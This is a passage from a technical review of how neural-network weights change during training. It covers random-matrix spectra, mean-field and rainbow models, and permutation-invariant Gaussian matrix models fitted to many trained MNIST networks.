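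The result describes some practical networks well. Lauditi and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and tracked the weights of one convolutional layer for thousands of steps. The bulk of the singular values stayed in place while a few moved away from it, and those few followed nearly the same path in networks 256 and 2,048 channels wide.

### What trained image classifiers look like

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from Thamm and colleagues. Their main network has 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 512 neurons and ten outputs. They drew its starting weights from the uniform Xavier distribution and trained it on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 100 epochs in batches of 32. It classified all its training images correctly and about 55% of new ones. They also trained a wider version and a small convolutional network, and examined three published ImageNet classifiers (AlexNet,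 VGG16 and VGG19).

In the second hidden layer of the main network, most singular values still followed a Marchenko–Pastur curve with parameters close to the original ones, and a few lay above the initial range. Thamm and colleagues set the curve's lower edge at the smallest singular value and fitted the upper edge and the variance to the data. The fit therefore shows that the bulk kept roughly its original shape, but does not rule out a modest shift or stretch.

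Their next test used the gaps between neighbouring singular values, after rescaling the spectrum so that the average gap is 1 everywhere. If the singular values were independent numbers, very small gaps would be the most common. In a random matrix neighbouring values repel each other, and the gaps s closely follow the Wigner surmise,

P(s) = (πs/2) · exp(−πs²/4)

which is zero at s = 0. Thamm and colleagues tested 22 layers across the networks, including three copies of the main network trained from different starts. None of them departed significantly from this law, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.99. They also fitted a more general formula with a parameter that is 0 for independent values and 1 for the Wigner surmise, and got estimates between 0.79 and 1.04. Over longer stretches of the spectrum, the number of singular values in an interval also fluctuated about as little as in a random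 matrix.

These results are weaker evidence for surviving randomness than they might seem from the p-values. Thamm and colleagues point out that the gap law is universal, whereas the overall shape of the spectrum depends on the kind of random matrix. Matrices with correlated entries can follow the same gap law, so passing the test does not show that the weights are still independent.

The third test compared the entries of each singular vector with a Gaussian of standard deviation 1/√m, which is approximately their distribution in a random matrix with m singular values. For most singular vectors in the trained main network, the test could not reject the hypothesis that the entries followed this distribution. The p-values fell only for the vectors with the largest singular values. The wider network, AlexNet and VGG19 showed the same pattern. In the convolutional layer, vectors at both ends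 of the spectrum deviated, but this result is less reliable because that matrix has only 300 singular values.

Thamm and colleagues then multiplied the main network's output by a factor α, as Chizat and colleagues had done, to vary how lazily the network trained.

| Training | α | Test accuracy | Spectrum of the second hidden layer | Singular vectors that look non-random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.5 | 52.7% | Most large singular values | Those with the largest and the smallest singular values |
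| Typical | 1 | 55.2% | Some large singular values | Those with the largest singular values |
| Lazy | 5 | 50.4% | Almost unchanged | None |

The number of outliers grows as training moves away from the lazy regime, as the signal-plus-noise model predicts. The gap test gave the same result in all three cases, so it did not distinguish lazy networks from rich ones.

### Where training reshapes the whole bulk

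All the networks that Thamm and colleagues trained themselves had ten outputs. When Lauditi and colleagues studied tasks with many more outputs, a fixed bulk with a few outliers no longer described the spectrum. In a residual network trained on ImageNet, the bulk of an early layer shifted towards smaller singular values and grew a tail beyond the upper edge. The change was even larger in the six-layer GPT-style language models that they trained on 4 billion tokens of web text. Training reshaped the entire spectrum at every width they tried, from 3 to 24 attention heads.

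A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary. These models had about 50,000 tokens, and the one with 12 heads was 768 units wide. If each output contributes its own direction to the gradient, there are more than enough directions to fill the matrix, and the learned part no longer has low rank. Lauditi and colleagues showed in a linear network that when the number of outputs grows in proportion to the width, even a single gradient step generally changes the bulk so that it no longer follows a Marchenko–Pastur distribution. This explanation is plausible but not yet established, because the calculation covers only one step and the trained networks differed in architecture and data as well as in the number of outputs. The published ImageNet classifiers that Thamm and colleagues examined also had many classes, yet their gaps and singular vectors still looked mostly random.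 However, those tests are much less sensitive to a change in the bulk's shape than a direct comparison with the starting spectrum.

The rank of the learned part also depends on what the network has to learn. In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) tracked singular values in image classifiers, image generators, speech recognisers and language models, and found that the largest singular values grew fastest in all of them. Networks that memorised random labels ended up with much higher rank than networks trained on the true labels. This fits the outer-product account, since randomly labelled examples have little in common, so their outer products do not line up.

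Yunis and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with strong weight decay. It fitted its training examples early but learned to solve new ones only much later. At that point its weight matrices became low-rank as a whole, meaning that the random bulk was now small compared with the learned directions. A network can therefore learn a few strong directions without keeping its starting randomness.

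### Signals that a random-looking spectrum can hide

Spectra alone cannot show that a matrix's starting randomness survived. Surviving randomness would make the spectrum look random, but a spectrum can also look random without it, as in the random teacher example. Spectra can also miss learned signals that fall below the BBP threshold. Ten perpendicular signals of strength 0.9 have almost as much total squared size as one signal of strength 3 (8.1 against 9), but in a very wide matrix they produce no outliers. They could still affect the network's output if its inputs lined up with them.

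The lazy network of Thamm and colleagues is a practical example. Its second hidden layer passed every test of randomness, yet test accuracy fell from 50.4% to 42.3% when they replaced the layer's trained weights with its starting weights. The layer had therefore learned something that its spectrum did not show. They found this structure by subtracting the starting matrix from the trained one. The largest singular values of the difference had clearly non-random singular vectors.

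The test on singular vectors can also miss learned structure, because it uses only the histogram of a vector's entries. In the network of Ba and colleagues, the learned direction has one entry per neuron, proportional to that neuron's output weight aᵢ, and these weights are Gaussian random numbers. That singular vector would therefore pass the test for randomness even though the gradient step created it.

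Some of the randomness in a trained matrix may come from training rather than from the starting weights. In the lazy network, the difference between the trained and starting matrices also had a random-looking bulk, with gaps that followed the Wigner surmise. SGD's random choice of batches is one possible source.

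## The view that randomness survives inside a learned covariance

Training could make the weights within each neuron depend on one another while leaving different neurons independent. The weight matrix would then still be random, but its rows would come from a new distribution that depends on the training data. Mathematicians have proved that this happens in very wide networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks it is a hypothesis, and the best evidence for it comes from one unusual kind of image classifier.

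### Neurons as samples from a changing distribution

*Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (2019) writes a network with one hidden layer as an average over its n neurons:

f(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ aᵢφ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Let θᵢ stand for neuron i's incoming weights wᵢ, bias bᵢ and output weight aᵢ. Reordering the neurons does not change the sum, so the output depends only on how the θᵢ are distributed. Because the multiplier is 1/n rather than 1/√n, training is not lazy and the distribution can change.

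Neurons that start out independent stay independent, for the following reason.

1. The gradient for neuron i depends on θᵢ and on the errors of the whole network.
2. Those errors depend on the other neurons only through the average. When n is large, the average is almost the same for every random start, by the law of large numbers.
3. Neuron i therefore follows a path that depends on its own starting values, but not on those of any other particular neuron.

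Write ρ for the distribution of neurons at a given time, and Ψ(θ; ρ) for the rate at which the loss would change if the network gained a few more neurons with values θ. With a suitable unit of time, each neuron moves downhill on Ψ, so dθ/dt = −∇Ψ(θ; ρ), and the distribution changes according to

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ)

*A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) proved that SGD follows an equation of this kind in the wide limit. *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2018) proved that the trained neurons become independent as the network gets wider. Probabilists call this "propagation of chaos", where "chaos" means independence.

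The result leaves open whether the weights within a neuron are independent of each other. Suppose each neuron has two incoming weights, so that a layer can be plotted as a cloud of points in the plane, with one point per neuron. The cloud starts out round, and training may stretch it along a diagonal. Knowing one of a neuron's weights then helps predict the other, but still doesn't help predict the weights of any other neuron.

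Independence may also fail if training goes on long enough. A result by Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden suggests that SGD eventually approximates its target more accurately than independent samples could, which would require neurons to compensate for one another's errors.

### Why the argument fails in deeper networks

A weight in a second hidden layer connects two neurons, and its meaning depends on both. If another training run produced the same first-layer neurons in a different order, the columns of the second matrix would need the same reordering. The distribution of the second matrix's rows therefore depends on the first matrix. Nguyen and Pham (2020), in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*, point out that the middle layers have several such symmetries, which interact.

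Using the same 1/n average in every layer causes another problem. If a neuron averages 1,000 inputs of size 1 with independent weights from N(0, 1), the result has a standard deviation of about 0.03. In the infinite limit it is zero, so all the neurons in a middle layer behave identically, as *Modeling from Features* (2020) explains. Nguyen and Pham proved that in common architectures with at least four layers and constant starting biases, training then shifts all the weights of a middle layer by the same amount. The initial draw survives almost perfectly, but the layer in effect has only one adjustable parameter. Ordinary initialisation avoids this because its weights have size 1/√n, not 1/n.

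### The rainbow model

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, proposed that the dependence between layers is a rotation. Their starting point was an earlier finding that wide networks trained from different random starts agree on which images are similar, even though their neurons respond differently. Here the similarity of two images is the inner product of their activations, which are the outputs of a layer's neurons. If two networks agree on all these inner products, the activations of one are a rotation of the activations of the other, possibly combined with a reflection:

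φ′(x) ≈ Aφ(x)

A neuron in the next layer computes w·φ(x). If the other network's activations are rotated to Aφ(x), a neuron there must have the rotated weights Aw to compute the same total, because (Aw)·(Aφ(x)) = w·φ(x).

The model builds a random network one layer at a time.

1. Draw the rows of the first matrix independently from a distribution π₁.
2. Compute the layer's activations and find the rotation that brings them closest, in mean squared error, to a fixed reference representation.
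3. Draw the rows of the next matrix independently from π₂, and apply the inverse of that rotation to them.
4. Repeat for each further layer.

The rows of a layer are thus independent once the earlier layers are fixed. If every π is a Gaussian with mean zero, each weight matrix has the form

Wⱼ = Gⱼ · Ĉⱼ^(1/2), with Ĉⱼ = Âᵀ Cⱼ Â

where Gⱼ is a matrix of independent N(0, 1) entries, Cⱼ is the weight covariance in the reference coordinates, and Â is the rotation for the previous layer. Training determines Cⱼ, and chance determines Gⱼ. The covariance factor keeps a few directions of the input and shrinks the rest. The random factor and the nonlinearity then spread the result over many neurons.

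This view overlaps with the description of trained weights as a random matrix plus a few learned directions. If the entries of u in the earlier model W₀ + c · uvᵀ are independent Gaussians of variance 1/n, every row has covariance (I + c²vvᵀ)/n, where I is the identity matrix, so the sum is exactly a Gaussian matrix with a learned covariance. With c = 3, the variance along v is ten times its starting value and the largest singular value is again about 3.33. No test on a single matrix could distinguish the two descriptions. The rainbow model adds a rule for how layers depend on each other and the prediction that other random neurons with the same covariance would perform equally well.

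### The convergence theorem

Guth and colleagues proved that wide networks built in this way all compute nearly the same function. Let φ̂ⱼ(x) be the activations of layer j, scaled by one over the square root of its width, and let φⱼ(x) be those of the infinitely wide reference network. If nₗ is the width of layer l, then on average over the random weights and the inputs

E‖Âⱼφ̂ⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x)‖² ≤ K · εⱼ²

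εⱼ = Σₗ nₗ^(−ηₗ/2), with ηₗ = (αₗ − 1) / (2(2αₗ − 1))

where the sum runs over layers 1 to j and K does not depend on the widths. The exponent αₗ describes how fast the variance of the activations falls from one principal direction to the next: the m-th largest variance is at most of order m^(−αₗ), and αₗ must be above 1. The same kind of bound holds for the network's output. The theorem also requires inputs of finite average squared length, a nonlinearity whose slope is bounded, and weight distributions with bounded second and fourth moments. The distributions need not be Gaussian.

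The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks slowly as the network widens. With α = 2, η is 1/6, so halving the bound for a single layer takes a network 64 times as wide. Guth and colleagues measured values of α close to 1 in trained networks, and at those values the bound hardly shrinks at all. The actual error still fell as they widened the networks, so the bound may be pessimistic.

More importantly, the theorem assumes the rainbow structure. A network with independent Gaussian weights has that structure before training, with every covariance equal to the identity. Whether SGD preserves it is an open problem.

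### How well trained networks agree

Guth and colleagues mostly studied scattering networks, a type of image classifier whose spatial filters are fixed wavelets (small wave-shaped patterns in several orientations). Training changes only the weights that combine each layer's channels (its separate feature maps). A scattering network with seven hidden layers reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly better than a standard 20-layer residual network.

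They trained these networks over a 64-fold range of widths. As width increased, the activations at every layer, after alignment, moved closer to those of a very wide network. In a residual network trained on ImageNet, the same happened in most layers, but in the last few the remaining error was still about as large as the activations.

To test the weights directly, they used scattering networks with three hidden layers, which reached 84% accuracy at large width. A layer's covariance is hard to estimate from one network because the layer has about as many neurons as each neuron has weights, so they rotated the estimates from several networks into common coordinates and averaged them. The leading directions agreed between networks, and the distance to the covariance of a much wider network shrank steadily as width increased. The remaining eigenvalues followed a Marchenko–Pastur curve that flattened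 as more networks were averaged, as expected if these eigenvalues reflect only sampling noise.

Projecting the weights onto about 30 of the 128 directions preserved the accuracy. The network can therefore classify without the other directions, though they may still contain learned structure. Agreement between covariances tests only the average products of pairs of weights, so it cannot show that the weights are Gaussian or that the neurons are independent.

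Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, extended the comparison to VGG-type networks, again with fixed spatial filters. They first corrected the eigenvalues for sampling noise. For example, in a square matrix with a starting variance of 1, an observed eigenvalue of 11.1 corresponds to a learned variance of 9, and any eigenvalue below 4 counts as noise. The leading directions were similar in networks trained from different random starts, and even in those trained on separate sets of ImageNet classes, although this similarity faded in the deeper layers.

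The learned covariance also reflects the task, as well as the architecture and the images. Guth and Ménard scaled their similarity score so that a random rotation scores 0 and a fresh sample from the same covariance scores 1. Networks trained on true labels scored only about 0.2 against networks trained on random labels, while networks trained on two different sets of random labels were highly similar up to the fifth layer. These networks were trained without weight decay, which would have shrunk the random component.

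In *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs*, Trockman and Kolter (2026) trained about 10,000 tiny image classifiers. Treating each network as one sample, they calculated the covariance between every pair of weights in a two-layer block, without aligning the networks first. The covariance matrix had stripes, which could mean that all the neurons in a layer share a random offset. A Gaussian rainbow model with mean zero predicts no correlation between different neurons, so it would not produce these stripes. A version with a nonzero mean could, because that mean would point in a different direction in each network. In small vision transformers, the weights of the two layers were also negatively correlated, which the zero-mean model does not allow either.

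### Replacing the trained weights with fresh random ones

In the strongest test of the model, Guth and colleagues replaced every trained neuron with a randomly sampled one. They estimated the covariances from a single trained scattering network with seven hidden layers and sampled a new first layer from the corresponding Gaussian. They then passed the training images through this layer, calculated the rotation that aligned its activations with those of the trained network, and sampled the next layer from the rotated covariance. They repeated these steps for each remaining hidden layer, then either rotated the original output layer to match or trained a new one.

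| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained scattering network | 92% |
| Fresh Gaussian weights, new output layer | 89% |
| Fresh Gaussian weights, original output layer rotated | 85% |
| Best untrained kernel that Guth and colleagues cite | 90% |
| Most other kernels with no learned features | below 83% |

The copy therefore keeps most of the accuracy without any of the trained hidden neurons, but its error rate is 15%, or 11% with a new output layer, compared with 8% for the original, so the covariances leave out something useful. The untrained kernel reaches 90% accuracy, so high accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not require learned features. The comparison between the trained network and its copy is more convincing than the copy's accuracy alone, because the copy became more accurate relative to the original as the networks got wider.

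Guth and colleagues also found that whitening the trained weights brings their spectrum much closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law. They found that training mostly amplified the starting weights along the learned directions, so the starting weights remained largely recoverable.

A theoretical result gives the rainbow model some further support. In *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features*, Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) derived an exact formula for the test error of Gaussian rainbow networks whose output layer is fitted by regression, in the limit of many inputs, neurons and examples. The formula also predicted the error of some networks trained with Adam on handwritten digits. But for trained networks they put the actual weights or measured feature covariances into the formula, so its success does not show that the weights are Gaussian. The match also holds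 in the lazy regime, and they state that the rainbow model describes only a subset of networks.

### Whether individual neurons matter

If fresh neurons work almost as well as trained ones, what the network has learned is in the covariance rather than in particular neurons. Linear networks are an extreme case. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) notes that the first layer's output can be rotated in any way and the next layer can undo the rotation, so a single neuron could represent anything. With a nonlinearity between the two layers, the next layer can no longer undo the rotation exactly.

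Evidence from trained networks is mixed. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) found that rotations aligned simple convolutional networks well and an 18-layer residual network less well. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that individual neurons matched across networks better than they did after random rotations, even between different architectures. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that in nearly every comparison between language models, the original neurons matched better than they did after a random rotation, but worse than the best achievable match.

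These results show that neurons aren't arbitrary directions, but they don't necessarily contradict the rainbow model. A neuron applies its nonlinearity to one weighted sum, whereas a randomly rotated direction mixes the outputs of many neurons. Two networks drawn from the same Gaussian could therefore match better neuron by neuron than after a rotation.

Network size may also matter. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that the individual neurons of two networks must match if both networks are close to the smallest that can solve a hard task and their representations in adjacent layers are equivalent up to a linear map. The networks that Guth and colleagues successfully resampled were wide for their task, so a neuron that matters in a small network may be replaceable in a large one.

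### Where a single Gaussian fails

Guth and colleagues repeated their analysis on ImageNet and found the Gaussian model inadequate at the widths used in practice. They connect this with reports that some neurons in ImageNet classifiers specialise in recognisable things. The model might work for much wider networks, but they did not show this. The random part may also be small in ImageNet networks, since the Marchenko–Pastur tail of the weight covariances was almost absent in their residual network.

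The success on CIFAR-10 also depends on the fixed wavelets. Ordinary convolutional networks learn their own spatial filters, many of which respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation. Suppose half of a layer's filters detect vertical edges and half detect horizontal edges, with random signs and equal strength. A Gaussian with the same covariance would not reproduce these filters, because it would draw the vertical and horizontal parts of each filter independently and so mix the two, which no trained filter does. In about three quarters of the Gaussian's filters, the weaker part would be more than a fifth as strong as the other.

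*Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* (Clark, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) derives a theory of wide recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another over time. One parameter controls how strongly training restructures the recurrent weights. At every setting, the input currents of different neurons are independent samples from one distribution. That distribution is Gaussian when training restructures the weights very little, and takes a non-Gaussian shape that depends on the task when training restructures them more. The theory describes the neurons' inputs, not the entries of the weight matrix, and it assumes that training includes added noise and has run to equilibrium.

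### Gaussian mixtures

Guth and colleagues suggest Gaussian mixtures as a next step. Each neuron then belongs to one of P populations, and its incoming weights w have the density

π(w) = Σₚ qₚ · N(w; μₚ, Σₚ)

where qₚ is the share of neurons in population p, and μₚ and Σₚ are that population's mean and covariance. In the edge-filter example, one population could contain the vertical filters and another the horizontal ones. The rest of the rainbow model stays the same, including the convergence theorem, which holds for mixtures too.

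Neuroscientists already use such models for recurrent networks. In *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020), the connection matrix is a sum of R outer products, so each neuron needs only two numbers per outer product and one per external input. A Gaussian mixture describes how these numbers vary across neurons. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* applied the idea to a network trained on a task in which context determines which sound matters. It compared the trained network with a resampled one and found a non-random population structure.

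*Finding the Task-Optimal Low-Bit Sub-Distribution in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses a different kind of mixture model, fitted to the histogram of a network's individual weights, to store them with fewer bits. Shuffling the weights would leave that fit unchanged but would destroy a mixture over whole neurons.

A mixture with enough populations can fit any network, since giving each neuron its own population reproduces the trained weights. A successful fit is therefore weak evidence unless it uses few populations. The evidence would be convincing if an ImageNet network with learned spatial filters kept most of its accuracy after its weights were resampled from a few populations.

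## Describing trained weights with a thirteen-parameter Gaussian model

The rainbow model describes the weights of one layer once the earlier layers are known. Hirst and Ramgoolam instead studied the joint distribution of all the entries in one weight matrix when the same network is trained many times from different random starts. They kept the Gaussian assumption but let the entries be correlated. An unrestricted Gaussian for a 10 × 10 matrix needs 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances, which are too many to interpret, but symmetry reduces them to 13 parameters.

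### Rotations and relabellings

The simple Gaussian with mean zero has a density proportional to exp(−Σ Wᵢⱼ²/2σ²). This density depends only on the sum of the squared entries, so it stays the same if an n × n matrix is treated as a vector of n² entries and rotated in any way.

A network allows far fewer changes. A rotation of all the entries would mix weights that connect different pairs of neurons. The nonlinearity also rules out rotating a hidden layer's outputs, as one can in a linear network. That leaves only relabelling: one can swap two hidden neurons, together with all the weights that enter and leave them, without changing the output. (ReLU also lets one double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, but that changes the initial distribution, so it is no help here.)

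Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, write a relabelling as

W′ₗ = Pₗ Wₗ Pₗ₋₁ᵀ and b′ₗ = Pₗ bₗ

where Pₗ is the matrix that reorders the neurons of layer l. For the network's inputs and outputs, P is the identity, because a pixel or an output class has a fixed meaning.

### Why training keeps the relabelling symmetry

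Training breaks the rotational symmetry of the simple Gaussian but preserves the relabelling symmetry exactly, at any width and after any number of steps. The argument compares two training runs.

1. Take a random start w and a relabelled copy Pw. The weights in each layer are independent draws from one distribution, so the two starts are equally likely.
2. Both networks compute the same function and have the same loss. The derivative for each weight in the first network therefore equals the derivative for the corresponding weight in the copy.
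3. If both runs use the same batches, SGD moves corresponding weights by the same amount. Adam does too, because its running averages for those weights also correspond.
4. The second trained network is therefore a relabelled copy of the first. Since the starts were equally likely, so are the results.

Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher proved this for SGD, Adam and similar optimisers in *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (2018). *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) also extends its symmetry proof to Adam. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) notes that the result probably fails for learned optimisers such as VeLO. It should hold for Muon, because reordering the rows and columns of an update reorders its singular vectors in the same way.

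The distribution over all possible runs has this symmetry, but a single trained network does not. Piven and colleagues point out that a finite collection of networks might not have it either.

Which reorderings leave the weight distribution unchanged also depends on the layer. Tsuchida and colleagues proved that the rows and columns of a matrix between two hidden layers can be reordered separately without changing the distribution. In the first matrix, this holds only for the side that corresponds to hidden neurons, because the other side is tied to the inputs. In the last matrix, it again holds only for the hidden side, because the other side is tied to the outputs.

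*Richer priors for infinitely wide multi-layer perceptrons* (2019) describes this property, row-column exchangeability, as a generalisation of independence. For an infinite matrix, a theorem by Aldous shows what it permits. Every entry can be written as

Wᵢⱼ = f(A, Bᵢ, Cⱼ, Dᵢⱼ)

where all the variables on the right are independent random numbers. Before training, only Dᵢⱼ matters, since every connection has its own draw. Training can add a dependence on A, which the whole matrix shares, on Bᵢ, which belongs to a row, and on Cⱼ, which belongs to a column. So symmetry survives training even where independence does not.

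### The thirteen parameters

Ramgoolam introduced the general model in *Permutation Invariant Gaussian Matrix Models* (2018) for matrices that represent the meanings of words. It assumes that the distribution stays the same when the same reordering σ is applied to both rows and columns, replacing each Wᵢⱼ with the entry in row σ(i) and column σ(j). This assumption is weaker than requiring the distribution to stay the same when rows and columns are reordered separately, so the model allows more parameters.

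A Gaussian's density is the exponential of a polynomial with linear and quadratic terms. To respect the symmetry, the polynomial can contain only combinations of entries that stay the same when the rows and columns are reordered in the same way. In *String theory mathematics and matrix data analysis*, Ramgoolam (2026) draws each combination as a graph, with a vertex for each index and an arrow from i to j for each factor Wᵢⱼ. Two graphs with one arrow give the linear terms and eleven with two arrows give the quadratic terms, for a total of thirteen parameters. The last column of the table shows which combinations also stay the same when rows and columns are reordered separately.

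| Sum over all indices | Graph | Unchanged by separate reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Wᵢᵢ | a loop | no |
| Wᵢⱼ | an arrow | yes |
| Wᵢⱼ² | two parallel arrows | yes |
| WᵢⱼWⱼᵢ | two opposite arrows | no |
| WᵢᵢWᵢⱼ | a loop with an arrow leaving it | no |
| WᵢᵢWⱼᵢ | a loop with an arrow entering it | no |
| WᵢⱼWᵢₖ | two arrows leaving one vertex | yes |
| WᵢⱼWₖⱼ | two arrows entering one vertex | yes |
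| WᵢⱼWⱼₖ | a chain of two arrows | no |
| WᵢⱼWₖₗ | two separate arrows | yes |
| Wᵢᵢ² | two loops on one vertex | no |
| WᵢᵢWⱼⱼ | loops on two vertices | no |
| WᵢᵢWⱼₖ | a loop and a separate arrow | no |

The number eleven can also be reached by sorting the matrix into patterns that reordering does not mix. For n = 10:

- Two single numbers do not change at all: the sum of all entries, and a number that compares the diagonal with the rest. They have two variances and one covariance.
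- Three sets of nine numbers describe how row sums, column sums and diagonal entries differ between labels. They have three variances and three covariances.
- A symmetric set of 35 numbers and an antisymmetric set of 36 make up the rest, with one variance each.

That gives 3 + 6 + 2 = 11 quadratic parameters, and the means of the two single numbers bring the total to 13. In the simple Gaussian with mean zero, both means and all four covariances are zero, and the seven variances all equal σ².

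The same construction needs fewer parameters when the matrices are constrained. In *Permutation invariant Gaussian matrix models for financial correlation matrices* (2023), it needs nine for symmetric matrices, and four if the diagonal is also zero.

To fit the model, one averages the 13 combinations, called invariants, over many matrices and solves for the parameters. The fitted model then predicts the averages of invariants with three or four factors, which were not used in the fit. If those predictions are wrong, the matrices are not Gaussian in the assumed sense.

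### A thousand small networks

Hirst and Ramgoolam trained networks without biases on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Each network had three hidden layers of ten neurons and ten outputs. They trained for 50 epochs using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 100. They did 1,000 runs with Gaussian starting weights of variance 1/10 and another 1,000 with the PyTorch default, a uniform distribution of variance 1/30. After every epoch, they studied the three square weight matrices, two between hidden layers and one leading to the outputs. They left out the first weight matrix, which is not square.

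They first tested whether the initial distribution still described the weights after training. For each invariant, they took the difference between its average over the runs and its expected value under the initial distribution, and divided it by the standard error of that average.

| | Gaussian start | Uniform start |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| Mean deviation before training | 1.06 | 0.88 |
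| Mean deviation after training | 64 | 234 |
| – first matrix | 25 | 127 |
| – second matrix | 57 | 229 |
| – third matrix | 110 | 347 |
| Largest deviation after training | 372 | 1,651 |

A mean deviation near 1 is about what chance alone would produce, so the initial distribution fits the weights at the start. The deviation of 64 after training rules out that distribution. The change was gradual, and earlier layers settled sooner. In both cases, the sum of squared weights in the third matrix deviated most.

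The standard errors are too small for several invariants. In the square of the sum of all weights, for example, each product of two different weights appears twice, once in each order. The paper's formula treats the two copies as independent, which makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.4. This kind of error may explain the largest deviation before training, which is 3.75 for the squared sum of the diagonal in the third matrix and drops to about 2.8 after a similar correction. It is too small to explain a deviation of 64.

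The uniform start's much larger deviations are mostly due to a smaller unit. Because its weights are smaller, the standard error for the sum of squares is about a fifth of the one for the Gaussian start. The sums themselves changed by similar amounts:

| Sum of squared weights | Gaussian start | Uniform start |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 3.3 |
| First matrix, after | 14 | 8.9 |
| Second matrix, after | 19 | 14 |
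| Third matrix, after | 27 | 19 |

The sums differed by a factor of 3 at the start and by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6 after 50 epochs, so the starting scale was still partly visible in the weights.

With the Gaussian start, accuracy had a standard error of 0.23 percentage points over 1,000 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 7 points between runs. The collection therefore probably includes some networks that learned the task badly, and the averages include their weights.

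### Tests with three and four factors

After rejecting the initial distribution, Hirst and Ramgoolam fitted the 13-parameter model to each set of 1,000 matrices and used it to predict 39 further invariants, 15 cubic and 24 quartic. This time they divided the difference between prediction and data by the standard deviation between runs. After training, these ratios were all well below 1 for both initializations, so they concluded that the model describes trained weights well. The fit was better in the earlier layers.

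Training made the model's predictions slightly worse on the whole for the Gaussian start, where the model is exactly right before training, and better on the whole for the uniform start. The improvement is clearest in the sum of the fourth powers, ΣWᵢⱼ⁴. The average fourth power is 3 times the squared variance for a Gaussian but only 1.8 times for a uniform distribution. By this calculation, the model's prediction for the uniform start is wrong by about five standard deviations before training. The error shrank quickly once training began, which suggests that the initially flat histogram of the weights becomes more bell-shaped.

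The 13 invariants used for the fit could not have revealed this. If the entries are independent, the expected values of all 13 depend only on the mean and variance of an entry, so a uniform and a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance give the same expected values.

Hirst and Ramgoolam also measured the total change with the Wasserstein distance. For two probability distributions, its square is the smallest average squared distance by which one must move samples of the first to turn them into samples of the second. If two Gaussians have the same principal directions, this is

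distance² = (difference in means)² + Σ (difference in standard deviations)²

where the sum runs over the principal directions. Without regularisation, the distance from the simple Gaussian grew throughout training, quickly at first and then more slowly. It was greater for later layers and for the uniform start.

### Adding L2 regularisation

In another 1,000 runs from the Gaussian start, Hirst and Ramgoolam added 0.01 times the sum of squared weights to the loss. This penalty, called L2 regularisation, tends to keep the weights small. Accuracy rose slightly, to 90.7%.

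When the loss directly penalised the sum of squares, the deviations from the initial distribution became similar in all three matrices, and many rose early in training and then fell. The sum of squares no longer deviated the most, as one would expect. The later layers ended closer to the simple Gaussian than they had without the penalty, while the first matrix moved away from it and then partly returned.

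However, the 13-parameter model fitted slightly worse. Most deviations were still well below 1, but those for ΣWᵢⱼ³ and ΣWᵢⱼ⁴ grew, and some exceeded 1. Hirst and Ramgoolam suggest that regularisation may break the permutation symmetry. That cannot be the reason here, because relabelling neurons does not change the sum of squared weights, so the argument for symmetry also applies to the penalised loss. The extra misfit must come from weights that are less Gaussian. The penalty may cause this by shrinking weights the network doesn't need and leaving others large, which would raise the fourth powers relative to the variance.

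### Two tests in different units

Hirst and Ramgoolam measure deviations in standard errors when they reject the simple Gaussian, but in standard deviations when they accept the 13-parameter model. With 1,000 runs, a standard deviation is about 32 (√1000) standard errors, so a deviation of 0.1 standard deviations in the second test would be about 3 standard errors in the first.

Converted the other way, the simple Gaussian's mean deviation of 25 in the first matrix becomes about 0.8 standard deviations, which is below the limit of 1 set for the 13-parameter model. The deviations for the second and third matrices become 1.8 and 3.5. The conversion is approximate because the first test uses the spread expected before training and the second uses the spread measured at the epoch being tested. Even so, comparing 64 with "well below 1" greatly exaggerates how much better the 13-parameter model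 is.

Some of the higher-order tests are also very hard to fail. One of them predicts the average of S⁴, where S is the sum of all the weights in a matrix. If S is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, then S⁴ has an average of 3s⁴ and a standard deviation of about 9.8s⁴. A model that wrongly predicted an average of zero would therefore have a deviation of only 3/9.8, or about 0.31. With the mean and variance that the first matrix had after training, the deviation would be about 0.45.

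Small deviations in the second test show that the model's errors are small compared with the differences between trained networks. This is enough for some purposes, but it does not establish that the weights are Gaussian.

### Five parameters instead of thirteen

The 13-parameter model requires rows and columns to be reordered together, but in a matrix between two hidden layers they belong to different sets of neurons. Hirst and Ramgoolam chose joint reordering because a solved model for it already existed, and they suggest separate reordering as a starting point for future work on non-square matrices. A separate paper by Ramgoolam also lists it as an extension. Neither paper counts the parameters that a model with separate reordering would have, though the calculation is short.

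When rows and columns are reordered separately, the diagonal has no special meaning, because any entry can be moved onto it. The only linear invariant is the sum of all entries. A product of two entries can be of four kinds: the same entry twice, two different entries in the same row, two in the same column, or two that share neither. The model therefore has five parameters, one linear and four quadratic, which correspond to the rows marked "yes" in the table of invariants.

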